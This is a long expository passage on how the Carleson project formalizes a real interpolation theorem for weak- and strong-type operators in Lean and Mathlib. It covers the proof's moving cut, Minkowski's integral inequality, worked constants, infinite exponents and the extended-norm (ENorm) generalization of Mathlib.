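MemLp f p μ means that f is in L^p, so f is measurable and has finite L^p norm. The hypothesis meas states that Tf is measurable for every f in L^p. Here "measurable" means that Tf agrees almost everywhere with a limit of functions that each take finitely many values. The two weak types already include measurability, but only for inputs in L^(p₀) or L^(p₁), and a function in L^p may be in neither. Suppose that T is the running average on L^1 and L^∞, but that for every other input its output is the running average multiplied by a non-measurable function with values 1 and −1. This T would satisfy every hypothesis except meas, because the others involve only the absolute value of Tf for such inputs.

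AESubadditiveOn takes four arguments: the operator, a property of functions, the constant A and the measure on the output space. Here the property is that f lies in L^(p₀) or L^(p₁), with ∨ for "or". For any f and g with this property, the inequality for T(f + g) must hold at almost every point. So f can come from one space and g from the other, as happens when one cuts a function in L^p by height.

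The set of exceptional points may depend on f and g. This matters for an operator defined as the supremum of a family of operators, since each member may have its own exceptional set. The union of these sets has measure zero if the family is countable, but may not otherwise. For countable families, the Lean file has a lemma that derives subadditivity almost everywhere of the supremum from that of the members, provided that the supremum is finite almost everywhere. A separate lemma covers families of any size but assumes that the members are subadditive at every point.

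The two weak-type hypotheses use HasWeakType, and the conclusion uses HasStrongType. According to *The distribution function d_f*, another page of the project's documentation, HasWeakType takes the operator, its input and output exponents, the measures on the two spaces, and a constant c for the weak bound. HasStrongType takes the same arguments. The weak norm in the code, wnorm, is the usual one except that the heights include 0, which makes no difference because Mathlib sets 0 · ∞ = 0.

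The constant c may be ∞. Rothgang (2025) proposed this change for HasStrongType in *Generalising WeakType to ENorm*, a thread on the project's online forum. Multiplying T by a number k should multiply c by the size of k, which with extended norms is an element of [0, ∞]. Otherwise, one would have to prove each time that the product is finite, which Rothgang thought would be tedious.

But a bound with c = ∞ restricts Tf only when f has norm 0, so the interpolation theorem needs a finite constant. Its constant, C_realInterpolation, is finite because it has the type of finite non-negative numbers, and a separate lemma proves that its defining formula never gives ∞ under the theorem's hypotheses.

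### Comparison with textbook versions

Becker and colleagues set out to remove unnecessary assumptions that are common in the literature, such as the requirement that the exponents be at least 1. Below 1, the L^p norm no longer satisfies the triangle inequality. For example, the indicator functions of (0, 1) and (1, 2) each have L^(1/2) norm 1, but their sum has L^(1/2) norm 2² = 4. The interpolation argument still works because it adds the distribution functions of the two parts of Tf, not their norms. Hunt already allowed every positive exponent in 1964, and so does Yung, whose weak-type corollary has the same conditions on exponents as the Lean theorem.

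Besides dropping the condition that T respects multiplication by numbers, the Lean version allows more general function values. Hunt, Tao and Yung work with complex-valued functions, which can be added, subtracted and scaled. In Lean, the input functions only need to take values in an additive monoid with an extended norm, such as the extended half-line [0, ∞]. An additive monoid has an addition and a zero but not necessarily a subtraction, and an extended norm can be infinite.

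The theorem requires even less structure on the outputs. Only their sizes appear in the inequalities, so it does not assume that they can be added.

The domain of T also differs. Yung's operator acts on a subspace of functions that is closed under multiplication by indicators of measurable sets. In Lean, T is defined on every function from X to the space of input values, including non-measurable ones, but the hypotheses restrict T only on the functions that matter for the theorem.

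The textbook theorems are more general in other respects. For p₀ ≠ p₁, the versions by Hunt, Tao and Yung require p ≤ q only at the intermediate point, not at both endpoints. For example, the midpoint between the pairs (4, 2) and (1, 4) is (8/5, 8/3). Since p ≤ q there, their versions give a strong bound, but the Lean theorem does not apply because p > q at the first endpoint. Tao and Yung also start from "restricted" weak bounds. Tao's version assumes a bound only for functions that are at most H in absolute value and vanish outside a set of measure W, and the output's weak norm must be at most a constant times H · W^(1/p). These versions rely on Lorentz norms, which the Lean theorem avoids.

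### The constant

Hunt states how fast the constant may grow near the endpoints, and Tao and Yung leave its numerical factor unspecified. Portegies and Rothgang emphasize that their proof yields one explicit constant for all cases. When p₀ ≠ p₁ and q₀ and q₁ are finite, it is

2A · q^(1/q) · ( 1/|q − q₀| + 1/|q − q₁| )^(1/q) · C₀^(1−t) · C₁^t.

If q₀ or q₁ is infinite, its term in the brackets drops out. If p₀ = p₁, the factor 2A becomes 1, because the proof does not split f. When the endpoints are (1, 1) and (∞, ∞) and A = 1, q = p and 1 − t = 1/p, so the formula reduces to the constant from the simplest case.

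The formula becomes more transparent if one substitutes the definition of q. A short calculation gives

q · ( 1/|q − q₀| + 1/|q − q₁| ) = ( 1/(q₀t) + 1/(q₁(1 − t)) ) / |1/q₀ − 1/q₁|.

The term for an infinite exponent on the right-hand side vanishes automatically. The denominator is the vertical distance between the endpoints in the plane of exponents, so the constant grows without bound as the segment becomes horizontal. The input exponents do not appear, so they affect the constant only through whether p₀ = p₁.

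Now take the endpoints (1, 2) and (2, 4) with t = 1/2, so that p = 4/3 and q = 8/3. The distances |q − q₀| and |q − q₁| are 2/3 and 4/3, and their reciprocals add up to 9/4. Multiplying by q gives 6, and the constant is

2A · 6^(3/8) · √(C₀C₁) ≈ 3.92 · A · √(C₀C₁).

For the operator S, all three of A, C₀ and C₁ are 1, so the L^(8/3) norm of Sf over the half-plane is at most about 3.92 times the L^(4/3) norm of f. To see how much of this is necessary, let f equal 1 on (0, 1) and 0 elsewhere, which has norm 1 for every exponent. Direct integration gives

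∫∫ |Sf|^q dx dr = q/(2(q − 2)) for q > 2,

which equals 2 at q = 8/3. The norm of Sf is then 2^(3/8), about 1.30, so the best constant for S lies between 1.30 and 3.92.

A different choice of endpoints improves the upper bound. S also has strong type (∞, ∞) with constant 1, and the pair (4/3, 8/3) lies a quarter of the way from (1, 2) to (∞, ∞). With these endpoints, the theorem gives an upper bound of 2 · 4^(3/8), about 3.36.

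The constant grows without limit near an endpoint with a finite output exponent. For the segment from (1, 2) to (2, 4), with A = C₀ = C₁ = 1, it is about 28 at t = 0.01 and 6.4 at t = 0.99. The growth near (1, 2) is unavoidable, because the integral for the test function above is 1/t. The norm of Sf is therefore t^(−1/q), which grows at the same rate as the theorem's constant.

Near (2, 4), however, the constant grows only because (2, 4) was chosen as an endpoint. If we interpolate between (1, 2) and (∞, ∞) instead, (2, 4) is an interior point, and S has strong type (2, 4) with constant 2 · 2^(1/4), about 2.38. Towards an endpoint whose output exponent is infinite, the constant stays bounded, and when p₀ ≠ p₁ it tends to 2A times the constant at that endpoint.

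## The general proof, step by step

Like the proof of the simplest case, the general proof cuts f at a height that depends on s, applies one weak bound to each part, and integrates over s. But with general exponents, the cutting height may have to grow faster or slower than s, or decrease as s increases, and exchanging two integrals is no longer enough to handle the integral over s.

Suppose first that p₀ < p₁. (If p₀ > p₁, we can swap the two endpoints and replace t by 1 − t.) Suppose also, for now, that all four endpoint exponents are finite and that ‖f‖_p is not 0. For each s > 0, let

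h = (s/d)^σ,

where d > 0 and σ ≠ 0 are numbers that we choose below. Let g be the truncation of f at height h and b the complementary part, so that f = g + b. Both parts change with s. Since p₀ < p < p₁, b lies in L^(p₀) and g lies in L^(p₁).

By subadditivity, |Tf| ≤ A · (|Tg| + |Tb|) almost everywhere, so at almost every point where |Tf| exceeds 2As, |Tg| or |Tb| exceeds s. Therefore

d_(Tf)(2As) ≤ d_(Tg)(s) + d_(Tb)(s).

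The two weak bounds limit the terms on the right:

d_(Tb)(s) ≤ (C₀ · ‖b‖_(p₀) / s)^(q₀) and d_(Tg)(s) ≤ (C₁ · ‖g‖_(p₁) / s)^(q₁).

### Choosing σ and d

A rough estimate of the two parts is enough to find σ and d. Where |f| > h, |f|^(p₀) is at most h^(p₀−p) · |f|^p. Where |f| ≤ h, |f|^(p₁) is at most h^(p₁−p) · |f|^p. Integrating gives

‖b‖_(p₀)^(p₀) ≤ h^(p₀−p) · ‖f‖_p^p and ‖g‖_(p₁)^(p₁) ≤ h^(p₁−p) · ‖f‖_p^p.

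To shorten the formulas, write M₀ = C₀ · ‖f‖_p^(p/p₀) and M₁ = C₁ · ‖f‖_p^(p/p₁). The weak bounds then become

d_(Tb)(s) ≤ M₀^(q₀) · h^(−q₀(p−p₀)/p₀) · s^(−q₀),

d_(Tg)(s) ≤ M₁^(q₁) · h^(q₁(p₁−p)/p₁) · s^(−q₁).

Since we want a bound on the L^q norm of Tf, both right-hand sides should decay like s^(−q). For b, this happens if h grows like s^σ with

σ = p₀(q − q₀) / (q₀(p − p₀)).

For g, the same reasoning gives p₁(q − q₁)/(q₁(p − p₁)). The two values agree because each equals

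σ = (q/p) · (1/q₀ − 1/q₁) / (1/p₀ − 1/p₁).

In the plane of exponents, the last fraction is the slope of the segment between the endpoints, and p/q is the slope of the line from the origin to the interpolated point. So σ is the ratio of these slopes. It equals 1 exactly when the segment lies on a line through the origin, as it does in the simplest case and for the endpoints (1, 2) and (2, 4).

With this σ, the two bounds are M₀^(q₀) · d^(q−q₀) · s^(−q) and M₁^(q₁) · d^(q−q₁) · s^(−q). One of them grows with d and the other shrinks, since q lies between q₀ and q₁. They are equal when

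d^(q₁−q₀) = M₁^(q₁) / M₀^(q₀).

For this d, a short calculation shows that both bounds equal (K/s)^q, where K = C₀^(1−t) · C₁^t · ‖f‖_p. This proves that T has weak type (p, q). The same d minimizes the sum of the two integrals in the strong bound below.

The scale d generally depends on the norm of f because the theorem doesn't assume that scaling f scales Tf by the same factor. With that assumption, we could rescale f to have norm 1 and use the same d for every input.

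For the endpoints (1, 2) and (2, 4) with t = 1/2, p = 4/3 and q = 8/3, the norm of f cancels, leaving d = C₁²/C₀. The operator S, which averages f over the interval from x to x + r, has C₀ = C₁ = 1, so d = 1 and the proof cuts f at height s.

### When the cut has to fall

Since p₀ < p₁, σ is positive if q₀ < q₁ and negative if q₀ > q₁. In the second case, the segment slopes downwards and the cut falls as s rises.

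The endpoints (1, 4) and (2, 2) both satisfy the hypotheses. With t = 1/2 the interpolated pair is again (4/3, 8/3), but now σ = −1. To bound the L^(8/3) norm, we multiply the distribution function by s^(5/3) and integrate over s. If b did not change with s, the bound for Tb would decay like s^(−4), and the product s^(−7/3) has an infinite integral near 0. If g did not change, the bound for Tg would decay like s^(−2), and the product s^(−1/3) has an infinite integral near infinity. So b has to shrink as s tends to 0 and g has to shrink as s tends to infinity, and a cut at a height proportional to 1/s does both.

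With (1, 2) and (2, 4), b must instead shrink for large s and g for small s, so the cut must rise as s increases.

### Adding up the heights

As in the simplest case, a strong bound requires keeping the norms of b and g as they are and integrating over s first. The identity for the L^q norm gives

‖Tf‖_q^q = (2A)^q · q ∫₀^∞ s^(q−1) · d_(Tf)(2As) ds

≤ (2A)^q · q · ( C₀^(q₀) · I₀ + C₁^(q₁) · I₁ ),

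where

I₀ = ∫₀^∞ s^(q−q₀−1) · ‖b‖_(p₀)^(q₀) ds and I₁ = ∫₀^∞ s^(q−q₁−1) · ‖g‖_(p₁)^(q₁) ds.

Written out, I₀ is

∫₀^∞ s^(q−q₀−1) · ( ∫_(|f|>h) |f(x)|^(p₀) dμ(x) )^(q₀/p₀) ds.

If q₀ = p₀, the outer power is 1 and we can exchange the integrals, as in the simplest case. Otherwise the power q₀/p₀ stands between them. Minkowski's integral inequality handles this. For a non-negative measurable function F of two variables and any r ≥ 1,

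( ∫ ( ∫ F(x, s) dμ(x) )^r dλ(s) )^(1/r) ≤ ∫ ( ∫ F(x, s)^r dλ(s) )^(1/r) dμ(x).

The L^r norm of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their L^r norms, by the triangle inequality. Minkowski's integral inequality is the same fact with an integral in place of the sum. For r = 1, the two sides are equal because the integrals can be exchanged.

To bound I₀, take r = q₀/p₀. Let F(x, s) be |f(x)|^(p₀) where |f(x)| > h and 0 elsewhere, and let the measure λ have density s^(q−q₀−1) on (0, ∞). The inequality then gives

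I₀^(p₀/q₀) ≤ ∫ |f(x)|^(p₀) · ( ∫_(h<|f(x)|) s^(q−q₀−1) ds )^(p₀/q₀) dμ(x).

For a fixed x with f(x) ≠ 0, the condition (s/d)^σ < |f(x)| means that s is below d · |f(x)|^(1/σ) if σ is positive, and above it if σ is negative. The inner integral therefore runs from 0 to this number, or from this number to infinity. It is finite in both cases, because q > q₀ when σ is positive and q < q₀ when σ is negative. Its value is

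d^(q−q₀) · |f(x)|^((q−q₀)/σ) / |q − q₀|.

After we take the power p₀/q₀ and multiply by |f(x)|^(p₀), the total exponent of |f(x)| is

p₀ + (q − q₀)p₀/(σq₀) = p.

This is the same equation that determined σ. Any other σ would leave the integral of a power of |f| other than the p-th, which can be infinite for f in L^p.

The result is C₀^(q₀) · I₀ ≤ M₀^(q₀) · d^(q−q₀) / |q − q₀| = K^q / |q − q₀|. In the same way, with r = q₁/p₁, C₁^(q₁) · I₁ ≤ K^q / |q − q₁|. Adding the two bounds and taking q-th roots gives the theorem with the constant stated earlier.

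The two applications of Minkowski's inequality need q₀/p₀ ≥ 1 and q₁/p₁ ≥ 1, which is why the proof assumes p₀ ≤ q₀ and p₁ ≤ q₁. The inequality can fail when r < 1. For example, let x and s each take only two values, replace the integrals with sums, and let F be 1 if x = s and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is then 2^(1/r), which is 4 at r = 1/2, while the right-hand side is 2. The restriction on both endpoints comes from this method of proof, since Hunt's version of the theorem needs p ≤ q only at the interpolated point.

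### The example with numbers

For the operator S with endpoints (1, 2) and (2, 4), both q₀/p₀ and q₁/p₁ are 2. Let f be 8 on (0, 1), 1 on (1, 9) and 0 elsewhere. The integral of |f|^(4/3) is 16 + 8 = 24. The cut is at height s, so b changes only at s = 1 and s = 8:

| Height s | L^1 norm of b | Integral of g² |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 16 | 0 |
| from 1 to 8 | 8 | 8 |
| above 8 | 0 | 72 |

The weight in I₀ is s^(−1/3), which has integral 3/2 from 0 to 1 and 9/2 from 1 to 8. So I₀ = 16² · 3/2 + 8² · 9/2 = 672. The weight in I₁ is s^(−7/3), which has integral 45/64 from 1 to 8 and 3/64 from 8 to infinity. So I₁ = 8² · 45/64 + 72² · 3/64 = 288.

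Minkowski's inequality gives the larger bounds (3/2) · 24² = 864 and (3/4) · 24² = 432. The L^(8/3) norm of Sf is at most 37.9 using the exact values of I₀ and I₁, and at most 42.5 using Minkowski's bounds. The theorem's constant also gives 42.5. For a function with only one non-zero value, such as the indicator function of (0, 1), Minkowski's inequality holds with equality.

### Proving Minkowski's inequality in Lean

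As Portegies and Rothgang report, Mathlib did not contain Minkowski's integral inequality when they started, so they had to prove it too. They add that their version is perhaps not yet in the ideal generality. (The library of the Mizar proof assistant had the inequality for infinite sums.)

The proof, in the Carleson project's *Carleson.ToMathlib.RealInterpolation.Minkowski*, goes through duality. For r > 1, let r′ be the exponent with 1/r + 1/r′ = 1. For a non-negative function G, the lemma representationLp establishes that

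‖G‖_r = the least upper bound of ∫ G · k dλ,

where k runs over the non-negative measurable functions with ‖k‖_(r′) ≤ 1. By Hölder's inequality, no such integral exceeds ‖G‖_r. If the norm of G is positive and finite, the choice k = (G/‖G‖_r)^(r−1) attains it.

If G has infinite norm, this choice of k does not work, so we approximate G from below. Suppose the space is the union of an increasing sequence of sets of finite measure. For each n, let G_n be the smaller of G and n on the n-th set, and 0 outside it. These functions have finite norms and increase to G. In the code, truncCut provides such approximations, and two lemmas prove that they increase with n and that their supremum is G.

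Minkowski's inequality follows in a few lines. Let G(s) be the integral of F(x, s) over x, and take any k as above. Exchanging the integrals gives

∫ G(s) · k(s) dλ(s) = ∫ ( ∫ F(x, s) · k(s) dλ(s) ) dμ(x).

Hölder's inequality bounds the inner integral on the right by the L^r norm of F(x, s) as a function of s. The least upper bound of the left-hand side over all k is ‖G‖_r, the left-hand side of Minkowski's inequality.

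To apply the inequality to the two parts of f in Lean, one also has to prove that g(x) and b(x) are measurable as functions of x and s together, which a proof on paper would usually omit. The file has several lemmas for this. It also restricts μ to the set where f is not 0, for the same reason as when exchanging the integrals in the simplest case.

### The same steps in the code

In the Carleson project, the main definitions for the cut are in *Carleson.ToMathlib.RealInterpolation.Misc*, and the formulas for σ are in *Carleson.ToMathlib.RealInterpolation.InterpolatedExponents*. *Carleson.ToMathlib.RealInterpolation.Main* combines the estimates into the theorem.

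| In the proof | In the code |
|---|---|
| truncation of f at height h | trunc f h |
| complementary part | truncCompl f h |
| a function of the form (s/d)^σ | ScaledPowerFunction |
| a cut height as a function of s, with its inverse | ToneCouple |
| the exponent σ | ComputationsChoiceExponent.ζ |
| the scale d | ChoiceScale.d |
| the cut with these values of σ and d | ChoiceScale.spf_ch |
| the inequality for d_(Tf)(2As) | estimate_distribution_subadditiveTrunc |
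| Minkowski's integral inequality | lintegral_lintegral_pow_swap |
| the bounds on I₀ and I₁ | estimate_trnc |

A ToneCouple consists of two monotone functions that are essentially inverse to each other, and a record of whether they increase or decrease. One function gives the cut height for each s. The other turns the condition that |f(x)| lies above the cut into a condition on s, which the proof uses when it integrates over s for a fixed x.

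This interface is more general than the proof needs. According to a note in the Carleson project's documentation, leaving the choice of function open originally seemed useful, but "in the end really only one function works for all the different cases". The interface could still help someone who wants to improve the constant, according to the same note.

One lemma, estimate_trnc, covers the bounds on both I₀ and I₁ for both signs of σ. It uses a function trnc, whose Boolean argument selects either the truncation or the complementary part. A second Boolean gives the direction of the cut, and the two together determine whether the integral over s starts at 0 or runs to infinity.

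### Infinite exponents

Since q₀ and q₁ differ, at most one of them is infinite. The exponent p₀ is finite because p₀ < p₁, and if p₁ is infinite, then so is q₁. This leaves three cases with an infinite exponent. In each, the part of f that belongs to the infinite output exponent contributes nothing, because the cut keeps the output of that part at or below s.

- If p₁ = q₁ = ∞, then σ = 1 and d = C₁. The cut is at s/C₁, as in the simplest case, and |Tg| ≤ s almost everywhere.
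- If q₁ = ∞ but p₁ is finite, then σ = p₁/(p₁ − p) and d = M₁. The rough estimate for g gives C₁ · ‖g‖_(p₁) ≤ s, so again |Tg| ≤ s almost everywhere.
- If q₀ = ∞, then σ = p₀/(p₀ − p), which is negative, and d = M₀. Here the rough estimate for b gives C₀ · ‖b‖_(p₀) ≤ s, so |Tb| ≤ s almost everywhere.

The Carleson project has a separate lemma for each case, which proves that the corresponding distribution function is 0 at s.

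The Fourier transform on the line is an example with q₀ = ∞. It sends f to

Tf(y) = ∫ f(x) · e^(−2πixy) dx.

The exponential has absolute value 1, so |Tf(y)| ≤ ‖f‖_1, and by Plancherel's theorem the L^2 norms of Tf and f are equal. The endpoints are therefore (1, ∞) and (2, 2), both with constant 1. For p between 1 and 2, the interpolated output exponent is q = p/(p − 1), and the cut is at the height

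h = (‖f‖_p^p / s)^(1/(p−1)).

The L^1 norm of b is then at most h^(1−p) · ‖f‖_p^p = s, so |Tb| never exceeds s. The theorem gives the bound ‖Tf‖_q ≤ 2 · (q/(q − 2))^(1/q) · ‖f‖_p. At p = 4/3 and q = 4, the constant is about 2.38. The Riesz–Thorin theorem also applies and gives the constant 1.

On paper, one might treat infinite exponents by taking limits of the finite formulas. The Lean proof avoids this by writing σ and d in terms of reciprocals. For example,

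d = ( M₁^(1/q₀) / M₀^(1/q₁) )^(1/(1/q₀ − 1/q₁))

is the same d as before when q₀ and q₁ are finite, and with 1/∞ = 0 it gives M₁ if q₁ = ∞ and M₀ if q₀ = ∞.

The exponents are more awkward because, as Becker and colleagues note, Lean's library doesn't define a^p when a and p both lie in [0, ∞]. The code therefore converts exponents to ordinary real numbers, which turns ∞ into 0. This is harmless for a reciprocal, because 1/∞ is already 0, but in a term such as 1/|q − q₁| it would silently replace q₁ = ∞ by 0. To prevent this, the code multiplies each of these terms by a factor that is 1 if the endpoint exponent is finite and 0 otherwise.

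### Functions of norm zero

If ‖f‖_p = 0, the formula for d can give 0 or an undefined quotient, so the code handles this case separately. Then f is 0 almost everywhere, so its L^(p₀) norm is also 0. The weak bound at the first endpoint implies that the weak norm of Tf is 0, so Tf is 0 almost everywhere and its L^q norm is 0.

This argument uses the weak bound because knowing what T does to the zero function is not enough. In Lean, T acts on individual functions, so two functions that agree almost everywhere could in principle have different outputs.

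### Equal input exponents

If p₀ = p₁, then p has the same value, and both weak bounds apply to f without a cut:

d_(Tf)(s) ≤ (C₀ · ‖f‖_p / s)^(q₀) and d_(Tf)(s) ≤ (C₁ · ‖f‖_p / s)^(q₁).

Suppose that q₀ < q₁ < ∞. The bound with q₀ is better for small s and the one with q₁ for large s. They are equal at s = d, where d is given by the same formula as before. Using each bound on its own side of d gives

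‖Tf‖_q^q ≤ q ∫₀^d s^(q−1) · (C₀ · ‖f‖_p / s)^(q₀) ds + q ∫_d^∞ s^(q−1) · (C₁ · ‖f‖_p / s)^(q₁) ds

= q · K^q · ( 1/(q − q₀) + 1/(q₁ − q) ).

If q₁ = ∞, then d = C₁ · ‖f‖_p and |Tf| ≤ d almost everywhere, so the second integral is zero. If q₀ > q₁, we swap the endpoints. The proof repeats the earlier calculation for a single function with general constants, and it does not need Minkowski's inequality.

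This case is also a limit of the moving cut. As p₀ and p₁ approach each other with q₀ < q₁, σ tends to infinity, so the height (s/d)^σ tends to 0 for s < d and to infinity for s > d. In the limit, all of f is in the complementary part when s < d and in the truncation when s > d.

### Two ways to cut a function

According to the Carleson project's documentation, the proof roughly follows Theorem 6.28 in Gerald Folland's textbook *Real Analysis*, but with a different truncation. Where |f| exceeds h, Folland's truncation has absolute value h and the same sign as f, which leaves a remainder of absolute value |f| − h. The Lean proof instead sets the truncation to 0 there, so the remainder is all of f. For example, if f(x) = 5 and h = 3, Folland splits 5 into 3 + 2, while the Lean proof splits it into 0 + 5.

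Capping is convenient because both parts have simple distribution functions. At height s, the remainder's distribution function is d_f(s + h), while the capped function's is d_f(s) for s < h and 0 for s ≥ h. So one can estimate both parts using d_f alone.

With the other cut, it is easier to work at each point x separately. As s varies, |b(x)| is either |f(x)| or 0, so |f(x)|^(p₀) comes out of the integral over s and leaves only a power of s to integrate. The same holds for g. Javier Duoandikoetxea's *Fourier Analysis* (2000) uses this cut to prove the theorem for equal input and output exponents, inserting the integrals of the two parts and then exchanging the order of integration. The general case needs Minkowski's inequality instead of the exchange. The Lean documentation cites this book for the technique behind some of its estimates.

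The simpler cut gives a slightly worse constant. In the simplest case, with endpoints (1, 1) and (∞, ∞), capping reduces the L^1 norm of the complementary part from the integral of |f| over the set where |f| > h to the integral of |f| − h over the same set. When we integrate over s, the factor 1/(p − 1) becomes

1/(p − 1) − 1/p = 1/(p(p − 1)),

so the final constant is smaller by a factor of p^(1/p). Together with the best division of the output height between the two parts, capping gives the constant p/(p − 1) when C₀ = C₁ = 1. This is exactly the norm of the running average, so it is optimal.

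The cut in the Lean proof needs almost no structure on the values of f. At every point, one of the two parts equals f(x) and the other equals 0, so f = g + b follows from the rules x + 0 = x and 0 + x = x. Capping f at h needs more. Wherever f(x) is larger than h, there must be a value of size exactly h and a remainder that add up to f(x). For example, suppose the values of f are natural numbers, each with itself as its size. If f(x) = 5 and h = 5/2, capping is impossible because no natural number has size 5/2, but the cut still works because 5 = 0 + 5.

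The first version of the code still defined the complementary part as f minus its truncation. A later version defines it directly, without subtraction. Becker and colleagues consider the new argument conceptually clearer, partly because it shows that subtraction is "not used in a meaningful way".

### Choosing a textbook proof

Portegies and Rothgang consulted several references before they began, and early work on the formalization suggested Folland's proof as a model. They write that in retrospect they should have done "an even more careful literature search and strategic planning". They attribute some of their difficulties to starting from Folland's proof, but they also say it had advantages, and they managed to generalize it in several directions.

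They changed the truncation but kept Folland's basic approach of cutting the function by height. The main alternative, called decreasing rearrangement, sorts the function's values by size. They think both approaches work equally well for L^p spaces, but that rearrangement is better suited to Lorentz norms, which they call arguably the most natural generalization. They also see a benefit in formalizing the two approaches in separate steps, because both are basic tools that belong in a formal library.

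## Functions that can take the value infinity

A supremum of averages can be infinite even if every average is finite. For example, let f(x) = |x|^(−1/2) for 0 < |x| < 1 and f(x) = 0 elsewhere. The L^1 norm of f is 4. For 0 < r ≤ 1, the average of f over the interval from −r to r is 2r^(−1/2), which tends to ∞ as r → 0. The supremum of the averages over intervals centred at 0 is therefore ∞, while the supremum for intervals centred at any other point is finite. The Hardy–Littlewood maximal function is a supremum of this kind, so it takes values in the extended half-line [0, ∞].

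The extended half-line [0, ∞] is not a normed space, because 1 has no negative in it and the only sensible norm for ∞ is ∞, while norms must be finite. When the Carleson project began, Mathlib defined membership in L^p only for functions into normed spaces. The first version of the interpolation theorem relied on that definition, so it did not apply to the maximal function, which was one of the main reasons for proving it.

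### What a conversion to real numbers loses

One way around the problem is to convert the output to real numbers. Mathlib's function toReal leaves finite numbers unchanged and sends ∞ to 0. The project first stated its bounds for the maximal function in this converted form. But van Doorn (2024) pointed out in *Hardy-Littlewood maximal principle for countable many balls* that the converted bound doesn't show where the function is infinite. In an extreme case, an operator that sends every input to the constant function ∞ would have every weak and strong type after conversion, because its converted output is always 0.

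The project needed a proof that the maximal function of an integrable function is finite almost everywhere. This follows directly from a weak bound on the unconverted function. Suppose that g takes values in [0, ∞] and has finite weak L^1 norm K. For every finite s > 0, the set where g = ∞ lies inside the set where g > s, which has measure at most K/s. Since s can be arbitrarily large, the set where g = ∞ has measure zero.

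The conversion can also break subadditivity. Take f as above, and let g equal 1 − f on (−1, 1) and 0 elsewhere. At 0, the maximal functions of f and g are both ∞, but f + g equals 1 on (−1, 1), so its maximal function is 1. The conversion replaces both infinities with 0, so the subadditivity inequality with A = 1 becomes 1 ≤ 0 + 0, which is false. A lemma in the Carleson project restores the inequality almost everywhere for sublinear operators, but it assumes that the outputs are finite almost everywhere, which does not follow from the converted bound.

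### The extended norm

The L^p norm of f depends only on the size of f(x) at each point, and the integral of a non-negative function may be infinite anyway. So the definition makes sense whenever each value has a size in [0, ∞]. In November 2024, van Doorn (2024), in *ENorm for measure theory*, proposed adding exactly this to Mathlib:

```
class ENorm (E : Type*) where
  enorm : E → ℝ≥0∞
```

Here E is any type of values, and ℝ≥0∞ is Lean's notation for [0, ∞]. A class attaches data or properties to a type. After someone registers these once for a given type, as an "instance" of the class, Lean looks them up automatically when a formula needs them.

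In a normed space, the extended norm of x is its ordinary norm, regarded as an element of [0, ∞], so it is never ∞. On [0, ∞], the extended norm is the identity, so the extended norm of ∞ is ∞. With this choice, the L^p norm of a function f into [0, ∞] is the p-th root of the integral of f^p.

The alternative was to write every definition twice, once for normed spaces and once for [0, ∞]. Mathlib already does this for integrals. Van Doorn disliked the duplication and expected it to get worse for operators. Strong type involves both an input and an output space, so its definition might need four versions.

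The class ENorm does not relate the size of a sum to the sizes of its parts, so most lemmas need more. Mathlib's *(Semi)normed groups* adds the conditions in layers:

- In a ContinuousENorm, E also has a topology, and the extended norm is continuous.
- An ESeminormedAddMonoid also has an associative addition with a zero. The extended norm of 0 is 0, and ‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖.
- In an ENormedAddMonoid, 0 is also the only element whose extended norm is 0.

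Normed spaces satisfy all of these conditions, and so does [0, ∞], where the triangle inequality is an equality. Pairs of real numbers (a, b) with size |a| show the difference between the last two layers. They form an ESeminormedAddMonoid but not an ENormedAddMonoid, because (0, 1) has size 0 without being zero. The interpolation theorem needs the middle layer for its input values and only the first for its output values.

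None of these classes requires the topology to come from the extended norm, because on [0, ∞] it does not. In the usual topology on [0, ∞], the sequence 1, 2, 3, … converges to ∞. But under the distance |x − y|, ∞ is infinitely far from every finite number, so the sequence does not converge to it. Mathlib's extended metric spaces allow infinite distances but require the distance to determine the topology, so [0, ∞] is not one of them. The classes for extended norms, unlike those for ordinary norms, therefore do not build on metric spaces.

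### Changing Mathlib in stages

The name ENorm already belonged to a structure that dated from 2020 and that no other part of Mathlib used. Yury Kudryashov had meant it for defining L^p spaces and was happy to give it up. The change to Mathlib then went through four stages, which Becker and colleagues describe with approximate line counts:

1. Add the class ENorm and its instance for normed spaces.
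2. Change the basic definitions, such as membership in L^p, to allow any values with an extended norm. This changed about 300 lines.
3. Restate lemmas with extended norms in place of ordinary ones, but still only for normed spaces. This changed about 1,000 lines.
4. Generalize the lemmas themselves, by replacing the assumption of a normed space with one of the weaker classes. This touched about 2,500 lines.

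For example, if f is measurable, g lies in L^p, and |f| ≤ |g| almost everywhere, then f lies in L^p. In the third stage, one would rewrite the inequality between real numbers as one between elements of [0, ∞]. In the fourth, one would allow f and g to take values in [0, ∞], and the proof would hardly change.

Other lemmas need a new hypothesis. On a space of finite measure, every constant function into a normed space lies in L^p. This is false for functions into [0, ∞], because the constant could be ∞, so the general lemma must assume the constant is finite.

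Portegies and Rothgang estimate that their project's modifications to Mathlib total about 2,500 lines, which is the size of the fourth stage alone. In addition, the generalization changed about 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 lines in the interpolation proof.

Changes on this scale are risky in ordinary software, where a mistake in a basic definition can go unnoticed for a long time. Here, Lean rechecked every proof after each step and reported the ones that no longer worked. Contributors could therefore stop after any stage and still have a correct library, and several people could work on different files. The old results also remain as special cases. Mathlib's *Normed (semi)groups* proves that the extended norm on a normed space agrees with the ordinary one with the single word `rfl`, which means that the two sides are equal by definition.

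In the Carleson project, van Doorn planned to change statements before their proofs were ready. The first task on the January 2025 list was to remove toReal from every statement about weak and strong types, using "sorry" in place of a proof where necessary. Lean accepts this placeholder with a warning, so other people can use the new statement in the meantime. Later tasks were to generalize the interpolation theorem and fill in the missing proofs. At the time, the definitions in Mathlib already used extended norms, but very few of the lemmas did.

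Adding a class can also slow down unrelated proofs, because Lean searches through the available classes whenever it has to interpret a formula. The change that introduced the first of the layered classes made an automatic check time out in a distant file, and Rothgang could not find the reason at first. The change entered Mathlib on 7 March 2025, about a month after Rothgang had listed it for review.

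### Three types of numbers

In Lean, every number has exactly one type. Measure theory in Mathlib uses three number types: the real numbers ℝ, the non-negative real numbers ℝ≥0, and the extended half-line [0, ∞]. The 2 in ℝ and the 2 in [0, ∞] are different objects, so a formula that mixes them needs a conversion.

Conversions from ℝ≥0 to either of the other two types respect sums and products, and Lean inserts them automatically. In the opposite directions, some numbers have no counterpart, so Mathlib has to assign them a value. The conversion from ℝ to ℝ≥0 sends every negative number to 0. If we multiply −2 by −3 and then convert, we get 6, but if we convert first, we get 0 · 0 = 0. Similarly, converting ∞ + 1 to a real number gives 0, but converting ∞ and 1 separately and then adding gives 1. Before moving a conversion past a sum or product, one therefore has to prove that the numbers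 involved are non-negative or finite.

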